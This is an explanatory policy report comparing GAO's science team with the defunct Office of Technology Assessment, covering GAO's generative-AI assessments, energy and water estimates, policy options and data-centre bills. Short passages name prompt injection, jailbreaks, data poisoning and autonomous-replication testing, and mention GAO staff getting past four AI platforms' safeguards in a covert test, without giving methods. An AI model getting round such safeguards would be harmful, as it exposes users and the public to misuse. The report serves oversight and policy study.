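# GAO's Technology Assessments of Generative AI and the Debate over Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

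## The Office of Technology Assessment and the GAO team that took over its work

Technology assessment is the study of how a technology works, what effects it may have and what policymakers could do about them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this work for the United States Congress from the early 1970s until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. A team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does similar work. In 2024 and 2025 it published assessments of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. Members of Congress have never settled whether a team inside an audit agency can do OTA's job. A House bill of October 2026 would create a successor to OTA called the Congressional Office of Technology (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte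 Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026).

### Why Congress wanted its own source of advice

Technology assessment has no single agreed definition. In the 1972 act that founded OTA, Congress asked for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines it as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect or delayed effects.

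In the 1960s Congress could already call on researchers and auditors, but many of the government's scientific advisers answered to the president. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's policy research agency, records several legislators' complaints about this. George Miller, chairman of the House science committee, told a 1963 hearing that members had to take a great deal on faith. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out the same year that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Some members replied that GAO or the Congressional Research Service could do the job, perhaps for less. Much the same argument won in 1995.

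### How OTA worked

Congress put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives. Each party held three seats from each chamber, so neither could win a vote alone. The chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. OTA's director was a thirteenth, nonvoting member, whom the board appointed for up to six years and could dismiss early. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote.

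Any committee chair could request an OTA study, either independently or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. Individual members of Congress could not request one on their own.

OTA relied heavily on outsiders. A standing advisory council of ten public members, plus the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, reviewed work when the board asked. For each study, OTA brought in panels and contractors early so they could help define the question. Representatives of organised interest groups took part, and outside experts reviewed the results. This process took time, and participants at a 2018 Georgetown workshop recalled reports taking 18 months or more.

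The finished assessments set out policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this approach in 2006. He argued that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons of each option so they can decide for themselves, rather than be told what Congress should do.

OTA produced about 750 publications over its life, but these included background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices).

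Accounts of OTA's staff differ, with some giving 143 people and others about 200. Congress capped OTA at 143 employees from fiscal 1985 through fiscal 1995, but the president's budget documents showed 193 staff in 1992, 210 in 1993 and 197 in 1994. The Congressional Research Service suspects that those totals had begun to include contractors. OTA most likely had no more than 143 employees, with contractors bringing the workforce to around 200 at its height and somewhat fewer by the end.

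Critics called OTA slow, biased and duplicative, charges its supporters still dispute. In 1995, while cutting the size of government generally, Congress gave OTA $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown. The House Appropriations Committee directed other agencies, such as GAO or the Congressional Research Service, to take on any functions worth keeping. Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO was an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists".

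### From a pilot study to a team of its own

GAO took up the work only after congressional negotiators told it in 2001 to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for one on technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It combined its ordinary audit methods with two meetings of outside experts, 35 in all, and published the result in November 2002. A second assessment, on cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, followed in 2004.

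The programme stayed small for some years after that. Bills in both chambers to give GAO explicit legal authority for technology assessment died in committee in 2004, and the House rejected a $30 million centre for the purpose. Congress instead steered the work through the reports that accompany its annual spending bills. It provided $2.5 million for fiscal 2008, which GAO treats as the start of its permanent assessment function, but gave no direction on the subject for fiscal 2011 to 2014. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, less than one a year.

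In 2018, spending negotiators encouraged GAO to create a more prominent office. In response, GAO formed the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) from existing staff in January 2019. The team began with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on demand from Congress.

The GAO team appears to have outgrown the plan. Graves and Lips (2021), in *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*, put its staff at more than 100 within about two years. In *Science and Technology* (2025), a report to Congress on its own capacity, GAO projected 175 staff for 2025, including 42 with PhDs. It also reported 32 technology assessments since 2019, or roughly five a year, including six in 2024.

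The figure of 175 is a projection from March 2025, and GAO as a whole has shrunk since. A month later the agency's head, Dodaro (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, expected total staff to fall from 3,571 to 3,445 within the fiscal year. His acting successor, Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, requested funding for 3,210 full-time posts, about 10 per cent below the level at the end of fiscal 2024. Neither gave a separate figure for STAA, but the team may well be smaller than GAO projected.

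The staff counts, 175 at STAA and 143 at OTA, are not directly comparable. OTA's employees worked on technology assessments and related studies, while STAA also audits federal science programmes. Between 2019 and early 2025, STAA issued 67 audit reports, about twice as many as its technology assessments.

### How GAO carries out an assessment

Under GAO's handbook, an assessment can start in three ways: a committee or member requests it, Congress mandates it in legislation, or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, starts it on his or her own authority. Requests and mandates take up 95 per cent or more of the agency's resources, according to Brown. Technology assessments are something of an exception, since GAO often starts them itself to serve several committees at once. Its 2023 report on fusion energy, for example, was meant for four committees and eight individual members. But requested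 and mandated work takes priority over work that GAO starts itself, which probably leaves these studies vulnerable when staff are short.

Managers first meet to accept the job and judge its risks. The assessment team then sets the scope, drawing on talks with any requesters, some quick reading and early interviews. It decides which uses of the technology and what period to cover, and whether enough information exists. One consideration the handbook lists at this stage is that the information may be proprietary. The team has to write down whatever it leaves out, because the scope limits what the report can conclude.

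The team then writes a design, centered on a table that GAO calls a design matrix. The table lists each research question, the information needed to answer it, the sources of that information, the method and the limitations. Senior staff approve the design before the main work begins, but the team can revise it as evidence comes in.

The evidence is mostly documents and testimony, with some direct observation. For an assessment of rapid tests for infectious diseases, a GAO team read agency papers and the scientific literature, interviewed officials, developers and users, and visited some of the developers. Interviews are good for explaining how and why something happens but weak evidence of how common it is, and the handbook warns analysts against generalising from a few cases unless they chose the sample for that purpose.

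Most assessments also involve a meeting of outside experts. Since 2001, GAO has had a contract with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, to help find and convene the experts. GAO looks for people from a mix of sectors and usually later asks them to check the draft for scientific accuracy.

Before drafting, the team meets internal specialists to agree on what the evidence will support. The draft then goes through legal and methodological review. An analyst from outside the team checks every statement against its source, a procedure GAO calls indexing and referencing. The outside experts and federal agencies with a stake in the subject can also comment. The team makes corrections and tells any requesters what to expect and when. GAO then publishes the report on its website.

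### Policy options and recommendations

GAO's audits usually end with recommendations that named agencies take specific actions. For instance, GAO has recommended that the National Cybersecurity Director lead the coordination of a national strategy on the threat from quantum computing. When Congress would have to act, GAO uses the softer label "matter for congressional consideration".

A policy option is weaker than either, because GAO describes a possible action and its advantages and drawbacks without advising anyone to take it. GAO addresses these options to policymakers in general, among whom it includes legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and industry. A 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to restore or replace damaged tissue, offered 11 options, including giving smaller companies better access to the government's regulatory experts.

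To write options, a team first sets a policy objective, a neutral statement of what the options are meant to achieve. In GAO's study of 5G networks, the objective was to achieve the capabilities and uses expected of 5G in the United States. The team then compares the options on points such as cost, legal implications, size of effect and the risk of unintended consequences. It may not combine these comparisons into a single ranking. A team can also decide not to set an objective, and the report then contains no options.

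The two products also differ after publication. GAO follows up its recommendations with agency leaders and Congress, and Dodaro reported that on average more than 75 per cent are carried out within four years. (GAO has since moved to a five-year measure, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*.) Of the 210 recommendations from STAA's own audits since 2019, agencies had agreed with 194 and carried out 94 by early 2025, though some were still recent.

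Policy options have no comparable record. The handbook's description of the follow-up stage covers the status of recommendations and any benefits from the work but does not mention options. GAO's *As Technology Reshapes the World, We Keep Congress Informed of Emerging Trends* (2025) counts more than 120 options in STAA's reports but does not say how many were adopted. Some of this may be unavoidable, because an option has no named recipient for GAO to ask. The missing record makes it much harder for GAO to show what its technology assessments changed than what its audits changed.

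### OTA and STAA compared

On paper, STAA writes much the same kind of assessment as OTA did, and OTA also stopped short of recommending policy. They differ more in who is in charge. Unlike OTA, STAA has no board of legislators, and it works under the procedures of an audit organisation with more than 3,000 staff. Graves and Lips, who want Congress to fund the team fully, saw getting clearance through that bureaucracy as the team's largest challenge. STAA also has a wider range of products, as GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* page shows.

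| | OTA | STAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | A board of six senators and six representatives, evenly split by party | The Comptroller General, through GAO's management; a council of outside experts advises |
| Who may request work | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Committees and individual members, Congress through legislation, or the Comptroller General |
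| What it produces | Assessments with options, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings | Assessments, some with policy options; two-page briefings; audits with recommendations; best-practice guides; data tools for auditors; quick advice to members |

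## What GAO learned about how companies build and test generative AI

GAO published its first two assessments of generative AI in June and October 2024. Senators Gary Peters, then chair of the homeland security committee, and Edward Markey had asked for both. They are Q&A reports, a short GAO format.

In its June primer, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, GAO explained how generative AI differs from older AI, which mostly sorts things into categories or makes predictions. It attributed the technology's rapid growth to plentiful training data, better ways of refining a model's answers and vast computing capacity. GAO listed 25 models from seven companies as of April 2024 and described possible uses in software, business, education and health care. It took those uses from published literature and warned that it had not confirmed them or judged how mature they were.

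### How GAO studied the developers

GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers how companies train, test and release their models, mainly those that generate text. GAO did the work between June and October 2024 but also used information it had been gathering since 2023. Staff interviewed representatives of eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. They also read the companies' white papers and model cards (short documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits), some research literature and a government report on attacks against AI. Outside experts commented on the draft. GAO does not mention its usual expert meeting when describing its method.

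GAO picked these eight because they were among the leading companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage AI's risks. That probably made them easier to interview, but it also limited the sample to companies that had already promised to manage those risks. The sample left out xAI, which makes the Grok models, and every Chinese developer.

The report's list of "common practices" has a similar weakness. GAO compiled it from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and from the developers' own publications. A practice could therefore make the list because the government had asked for it or because companies wrote that they did it, and GAO did not observe any of the practices in use.

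### What the companies described

Developers told GAO that they measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. They may publish their scores next to a competitor's to show where their model does better. Researchers have found that scores are hard to interpret because there are few agreed standards for running the tests, and that test questions can leak into the training data, so a model may have already seen them.

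Before a company releases a model, teams of engineers, subject experts, specialists in responsible AI and lawyers review it for safety problems and for sexual, graphic or otherwise harmful content. If they find problems, the company may delay the release or change the model. One expert cautioned that a company may not review all its models this way.

Companies also use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix any weaknesses they find. The testers come from cybersecurity and fields such as law, education and health care. Several companies told GAO that they test for autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human help), dangerous cyber abilities, and risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies' approaches vary, and experts told GAO that red teaming does not always find a weakness or lead to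 a fix.

After release, companies monitor for uses that break their rules. One developer said it collects information from users who break them and restricts their access. Companies also have internal privacy and safety policies on how to select training data and prevent harmful output. One policy emphasises diversity of gender, race and ethnicity in the data, which GAO thought might make discriminatory output less likely.

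The developers acknowledged in their documents that models still make confident false statements, show bias and are vulnerable to attack. GAO added that when companies release a model, they may promote its new capabilities rather than advertise these limits. It named three classes of attack: prompt injection and jailbreaks, which work through the text a user enters, and data poisoning, which targets the training process. GAO's experts said that prompt-based attacks require no advanced programming skill. Developers said that they defend against attacks mainly through red teaming and monitoring, and that attackers keep looking for new methods.

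### Training data and personal information

A generative model may need millions to trillions of data points. Developers collect much of this from the public internet, including web pages, books, code and social media posts. They also license material that is hard to find online, such as long-form writing and conversations. Some use what their customers type, but let them opt out.

The fact that a work is publicly available does not mean a company may legally use it. Some developers argued that training on copyrighted material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but GAO called the question unclear. The companies had not disclosed how much copyrighted material their training data contained.

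Developers can protect personal information by filtering the data before training, for example by leaving out websites that collect personal details. One expert told GAO that email addresses are relatively easy to find and remove, while identification numbers are harder. One company also uses red teaming to check whether its model has memorised personal information.

### Where the method stops

GAO wrote that "we did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices", and added that their efficacy may not be fully known. The senators had asked for a description, which partly explains why GAO did no evaluation. But the report lacks the figures a legislator would most want, such as how often a review delayed a release, how many weaknesses red teaming found and how many of those the company fixed.

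GAO did not have enough information to evaluate the developers' training data. The developers treat the details as proprietary and gave GAO little beyond what their model cards already contained. Many said only that they used publicly available information from the internet. GAO concluded that without more information on how companies select their data, it could not judge whether they follow their own privacy and safety policies. One expert told GAO that companies had become less open about training data over time. GAO similarly lacked company data on energy and water use in its April 2025 assessment.

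The October 2024 report offers no policy options or recommendations. It is a good record of what eight companies said they were doing in 2024, and it showed Congress that they had refused to share details. It is much weaker evidence that the companies followed these practices consistently, and no evidence that the practices worked.

### How quickly the description dated

GAO spent about four months on the October report, far less time than OTA reportedly needed for its reports. Parts of the GAO report still became outdated quickly. For example, its passage on benchmarks includes a table of five tests that were largely too easy for the best models by early 2026.

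The results below come from an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, as summarised in The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Some results come from a harder test of the same skill.

| Test in GAO's table | What it measures, according to GAO | Results in the 2026 survey |
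|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General reasoning | Leading models score above 87 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version |
| MATH | Mathematical problem solving | Models beat the human baseline on competition-level maths |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | Much easier than the competition-level maths on which models beat the human baseline |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions and answers | Models beat the human baseline on PhD-level science questions |
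| HumanEval | Python coding tasks | The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test based on real software problems, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent |

A test is no longer useful for comparing the leading models once they all score near the top. The United Nations University noted that models now reach this point within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. The benchmarks listed in any printed report will probably become outdated in the same way.

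A more lasting limitation of GAO's table is that all five tests measure what a model can do and none measures how safe it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few do so for tests of responsible AI. That part of GAO's report might have stayed useful for longer if GAO had recorded which safety results each of its eight companies published.

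### What GAO can demand from agencies

GAO has much stronger evidence when it studies the government's own use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July audit by STAA and GAO's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, examined 12 federal agencies. Eleven of them must file inventories of their AI uses (the Department of Defense is exempt). Those 11 reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while their total reported AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110.

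GAO staff checked the agencies' inventories for duplicates, errors and missing entries, picked out the uses that seemed to involve generative AI and asked the agencies to check the result. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of that department's entries. GAO judged the inventories good enough for a general overview, despite problems with their quality.

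The increase partly reflects uses not yet in operation, since 159 of the 282 were still at the stage of an initial idea, a purchase or development. About 61 per cent of the uses were for internal support work such as writing, searching for information and summarising reports. Officials at ten of the 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy, such as that on privacy, could make the technology harder to adopt.

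This audit made no recommendations. In an earlier review of AI in government, GAO made recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten agreed with theirs, but GAO had no comparable way to press the eight developers.

The difference is largely legal. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, federal agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the record, the Comptroller General can report this to the President, Congress and other officials. After another 20 days, GAO can sue, and a court can punish an agency head who disobeys its order. There are exceptions, including for foreign intelligence. GAO (2019) explains in its protocols for working with agencies that its access also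 covers confidential business data in agency files, so it could read a developer's confidential documents if an agency already had them.

Agencies do not always give GAO the information it requests. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) describes an 18-month audit of the access that teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had to computer systems at six agencies. Two agencies did not respond to GAO's requests, and the other four gave incomplete answers. Some cited pending lawsuits. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party.

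GAO rejected all of these reasons. The ranking-member argument looks weak, because the law also lets the Comptroller General evaluate a government programme on his or her own initiative. But GAO finished the audit without the information. A legal right to records is of limited use to Congress if enforcing it requires a lawsuit that could take longer than the study.

### What GAO can demand from companies

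GAO has no general right to a private company's records. It can subpoena them only where another law or the company's agreement already gives it access. For the 2024 reports, GAO relied on what the eight developers chose to share.

Federal contracts are the main way around this. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2025) sets out standard clauses for negotiated contracts that let GAO examine records directly pertinent to the contract and interview the contractor's current employees about the transactions. A company that sells a model to an agency might have to show GAO its records of the sale. Its training data would be harder to get, since the company could argue that data collected for a general-purpose product has little to do with one contract.

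GAO can also test products that anyone can use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test in which GAO staff got past the safeguards of four popular AI platforms and obtained information that could help an attacker. Kevin Walsh, a director in GAO's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, presented the work in November 2026.

### The 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity

Two days after releasing that test, GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a full technology assessment. Staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multiday meeting of experts. The report covers how attackers and defenders use AI, so it adds little about how companies train their models.

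In 2024, GAO mostly described what attackers might do with generative AI, but by 2026 it could cite incidents from industry reports, including one in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack. It also pointed to the growing use of AI agents, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Generative AI also helps defenders, for instance by finding weaknesses in source code and quickly reading through large amounts of network data.

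GAO found that there are still no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's offensive or defensive cyber abilities. Researchers had raised a similar problem with benchmarks in the October 2024 report. Agencies therefore have no standard test for choosing a security tool, and developers' claims about a model's cyber risk are hard to check.

Unlike the October 2024 report, this assessment offers policy options. The 16 options fall under four goals: filling gaps in cybersecurity guidance, filling gaps in research, governing AI tools throughout their use and strengthening the workforce. They include expanding environments for testing AI, requiring a person to authorise consequential security actions that an AI system initiates, and keeping a predictable, rule-based fallback for critical functions. None of them addresses GAO's lack of access to developers' training data, the obstacle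 it met in 2024.

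## GAO's estimates of environmental and human effects, and its policy options

GAO published *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, its third assessment of the technology, on 22 April 2025. Senators Markey and Peters had asked for this one too. They wanted a detailed study of generative AI's potential harms and ways to reduce them, according to Senator Markey's office (2025). GAO worked on it for about 17 months, from November 2023 to April 2025. This was nearly as long as OTA reportedly needed and far longer than the October 2024 report took.

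GAO staff interviewed agency officials and researchers in industry and universities, held an expert meeting, attended AI conferences, and read agency documents and other literature. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* called the 47-page report a meta-analysis of existing data. The accuracy of GAO's figures therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates it used.

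GAO had few existing estimates of generative AI's environmental effects to draw on. It found that companies generally do not report how much energy and water their generative AI uses. Most published estimates cover the energy used and carbon emitted in training a model, and few cover water. GAO could not determine what share of data centres' electricity goes to generative AI.

### Training emissions and data centre demand

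GAO put training emissions at 552 tonnes for OpenAI's GPT-3, about 1,248 for Google's Gemma 2 and 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The last two match figures Google and Meta published. The GPT-3 figure matches a 2021 calculation by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. Meta's figure reflects the power mix of the local grid. After counting its purchases of clean energy, Meta put the same emissions at zero, so the three figures are a poor basis for ranking the models.

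The emissions from training a model also depend on where it is trained. GAO noted that hydropower supplies 44 per cent of electricity in the northwestern United States, while coal supplies 38 per cent in the Midwest. Training the same model would therefore cause lower emissions in the northwest.

GAO wrote that new data centres often need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, enough to power 80,000 to 800,000 households. GAO's wording closely follows a sentence by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. CBS News later attributed the comparison to GAO. According to MeriTalk, GAO estimated that computing equipment uses 40 to 50 per cent of a data centre's energy and cooling uses about 40 per cent.

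GAO cited International Energy Agency estimates that data centres accounted for about 4 per cent of US electricity demand in 2022 and could reach 6 per cent in 2026. These percentages cover all data centre activity, including work unrelated to AI.

Other forecasts are higher. Four months before GAO's report, the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) announced an estimate that data centres' energy use would double or triple by 2028, reaching between 6.7 and 12 per cent of US electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updates the work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and estimates 11.8 per cent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

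Data centres' global power consumption recently jumped 17 per cent (Storrow, 2026). In the US, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expects data centres and new manufacturing to push the country's total electricity use up 2 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether the 6 per cent forecast for 2026 was right. The Berkeley estimates come from a model that combines equipment shipments with assumptions about how much power each device uses. EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

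### Electricity and water per query

GAO also estimated that a trained model answering 250 million queries a day would use as much electricity as 26,071 US households, plus 1,100,836 gallons of water. That is roughly 17 millilitres of water per query and, at about 29 kilowatt-hours per household per day, 3 watt-hours of electricity.

These totals look more precise than they are. At exactly 3 watt-hours each, 250 million queries a day would use as much electricity as 26,071 households that each use 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Half a litre of water for every 30 queries gives almost exactly GAO's number of gallons. GAO seems to have multiplied two rounded estimates by 250 million without rounding the results.

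The 3 watt-hour figure may also come from EPRI. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* cites EPRI figures of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 for an ordinary Google search. GAO likewise quoted an estimate that generative AI could cost ten times as much as a keyword search.

Four months after GAO's report, Google published lower figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). In May 2025, the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. GAO's implied figures are about 12 times higher for electricity and 64 times higher for water.

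Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Google's total includes idle machines and data centre overheads. When Google counted only the AI chips at work, its figures fell to 0.10 watt-hours and 0.12 millilitres of water. But its water figure leaves out the water power stations use to generate the electricity, which some academic estimates include. Google also lowers its emissions figure to account for the clean energy it buys.

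Google's figure is a median, so a small number of very demanding prompts could raise the average well above it. It covers only text prompts, not images or video. The figure is good evidence that an ordinary text prompt used little energy by 2025, but it cannot show how much energy Gemini uses in total.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar estimate for water use. TechSpot applied it to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts and got about 212,500 gallons a day, or 0.3 millilitres per prompt. TechSpot also reported estimates for individual OpenAI models ranging from 0.1 to 30 millilitres, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of company.

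At Google's rates, the 250 million daily queries in GAO's example would use only as much electricity as about 2,100 households, and about 17,000 gallons of water a day. But ChatGPT alone was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at the same rate would use as much electricity as about 21,000 households, not far below GAO's original total. GAO's estimate per query was probably too high for ordinary text prompts, and its example assumed far too few queries.

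The same arithmetic suggests that researchers should pay more attention to everyday use. At 0.03 grams each, 2.5 billion prompts a day would cause about 75 tonnes of daily emissions, passing GPT-3's training emissions in just over a week.

### Five risks without numbers

The second half of GAO's assessment covers effects on people. *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the five risks: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability.

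GAO used "unsafe systems" to mean models that give inaccurate information, produce undesirable content or help someone do harm. A model harms privacy when it repeats personal details from its training data. The cybersecurity risk includes attacks on the models themselves, such as the jailbreaks GAO described in October 2024. Bias in the training data can lead to unfair treatment of some groups.

Unclear accountability makes the other four harder to deal with. If a model causes harm, the fault could lie with the company that trained it, the business that built a product on it or the person who used it. GAO said fault is hard to assign partly because the models are "black boxes", meaning that even their designers do not fully understand how the models produce their outputs.

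GAO did not quantify any of these risks. It explained that the technology was changing quickly and that developers did not disclose some key technical information, as it had already found with training data. Disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because developers themselves cannot fully explain why their models produce particular answers.

Still, GAO was stricter on human effects than on environmental effects, where it quoted rough outside estimates despite the missing data. It could also have quoted published error rates or counts of reported incidents, with a warning about their quality. GAO cited possible job losses as a reason for the study, yet none of the five risks is about employment.

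### The six policy options

GAO set out three options for each kind of effect. One in each set is to carry on with current efforts.

| Option | Who would act | Examples GAO gives | Drawbacks GAO lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environmental effects:** maintain the status quo | Those already working on the problem | Continue improving hardware, algorithms and models; continue current agency work | May not fully address the problems, given gaps in knowledge and uncertain demand |
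| Improve data collection and reporting | Industry and developers | Share the effects of making and disposing of equipment; report model details, infrastructure, energy, carbon and water | Companies may consider the information proprietary; separating generative AI from other computing could be difficult |
| Encourage innovation | Government, developers and researchers | Develop models, training methods, hardware and infrastructure that use fewer resources | May need better data from industry first; companies may resist until they understand the costs |
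| **Human effects:** maintain the status quo | Government | Continue existing policy work on AI | Existing policies cover AI in general, and some are not fully in place, so they may miss problems specific to generative AI |
| Encourage the use of AI frameworks | Developers and government | Write acceptable use policies; promote existing risk frameworks | Testing and outside review may be insufficient, costly and slow; frameworks may not keep up with the technology |
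| Share best practices and establish standards | Industry and standards bodies | Identify where standards would help most; set up ways to share knowledge | Agreement among many organisations takes time and money |

The reporting option matters most for the environment, since GAO acknowledged that innovation may depend on better data. GAO lists useful things to report but does not specify which agency would collect the information, which companies would report, how they should measure their energy use or when they would have to start.

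The option also does little to address the first drawback GAO listed, that companies may not want to share information. GAO's examples rely on companies choosing to share it, and encouragement alone seems unlikely to persuade a company that considers its electricity use a trade secret.

ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues for data centre transparency by citing the energy crisis of the 1970s. At the time, the federal government relied on figures that energy companies provided voluntarily, and the public came to distrust them. Senator Glenn Beall told a 1974 hearing that people were asking whether there was really an oil shortage.

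GAO could have described compulsory reporting as another option, with its costs and legal difficulties. The examples in its summary do not include it.

The options on human effects are even more general. The most concrete one cites two existing documents, GAO's AI Accountability Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It also gives the example that developers could write acceptable use policies, though GAO's October 2024 report had already described leading companies monitoring for uses that break their rules.

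### What Congress has done about reporting

On 28 April 2025, within a week of the report's publication, Markey cited it in urging his colleagues to pass his Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. He had introduced the bill in February 2024, more than a year before GAO published anything on the subject.

The 2024 bill directed NIST to develop standards for measuring AI's environmental effects and a voluntary system for reporting them. In June 2026, Markey introduced a much tougher version in the Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*. It would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on energy, water, pollution and electronic waste. EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information.

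EPA could fine an operator whose report was six months late. The bill does not set the amount of the fine or provide extra money to run the system, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes. Representative Don Beyer, who also co-leads the effort to create a successor to OTA, introduced the House version.

This bill answers most of the practical questions GAO left open, but it does not credit GAO. Its findings cite the Energy Department and EIA. The announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026) does not mention GAO either, although Markey had requested the assessment.

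Several other bills resemble GAO's reporting option without any evident link to it:

- The Data Center Transparency Act of January 2026 would have EPA and EIA report on data centres. EPA's reports, which would include water consumption, would come every three months, according to BillTrack50 (2026).
- The Data Center Oversight Act of October 2026 would have EIA collect and publish each operator's energy and water use. Companies that failed to report could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.
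- The Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act would make developers disclose a project's expected demand for resources when they apply for a new federal permit. Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, reported its introduction in the first week of December.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats take control of the House that month, which may improve the chances of new versions.

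Congress has passed one narrower measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which mostly speeds up permits for energy projects. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) described it as a major boost to the AI boom. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 in November 2026 and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines, LNG terminals* (2026). It then went to President Trump for his signature.

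The act also requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the electricity industry, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). This would improve the figures for electricity but not those for water.

### What agencies and companies have done

In March 2026 EIA began three voluntary pilot surveys on its own initiative, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it identified 196 companies running data centres. On 27 November it proposed an annual national survey of every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity. It expects about 1,400 responses a year and plans to start in 2027.

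The proposal is the closest any agency has come to GAO's reporting option, though Voltgrid News links it to EIA's own pilots rather than to GAO. It still needs approval from the White House budget office, and the notice does not make clear whether companies would have to respond. EIA would publish only combined figures, so the public could not compare companies. The notice covers energy but does not mention water.

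Even a complete survey would not answer one of GAO's main questions, because EIA would be surveying whole data centres, which run generative AI alongside other software. GAO had warned that companies would find it difficult to separate the two, and this will probably get harder as they build generative AI into more of their products.

Google's August 2025 paper comes closest of any company's to what GAO suggested, since it gives energy, carbon and water figures for a named product. Google said it did the work because AI use was growing. At the time, CBS News noted that no regulation required companies to disclose how much energy or water their AI tools use.

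Adoption of the options on human effects is much harder to trace. Both frameworks GAO named were available before its report, and leading developers already had rules for users, so a company that adopts a framework or user rules now may not be responding to GAO.

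## Relying on GAO or reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

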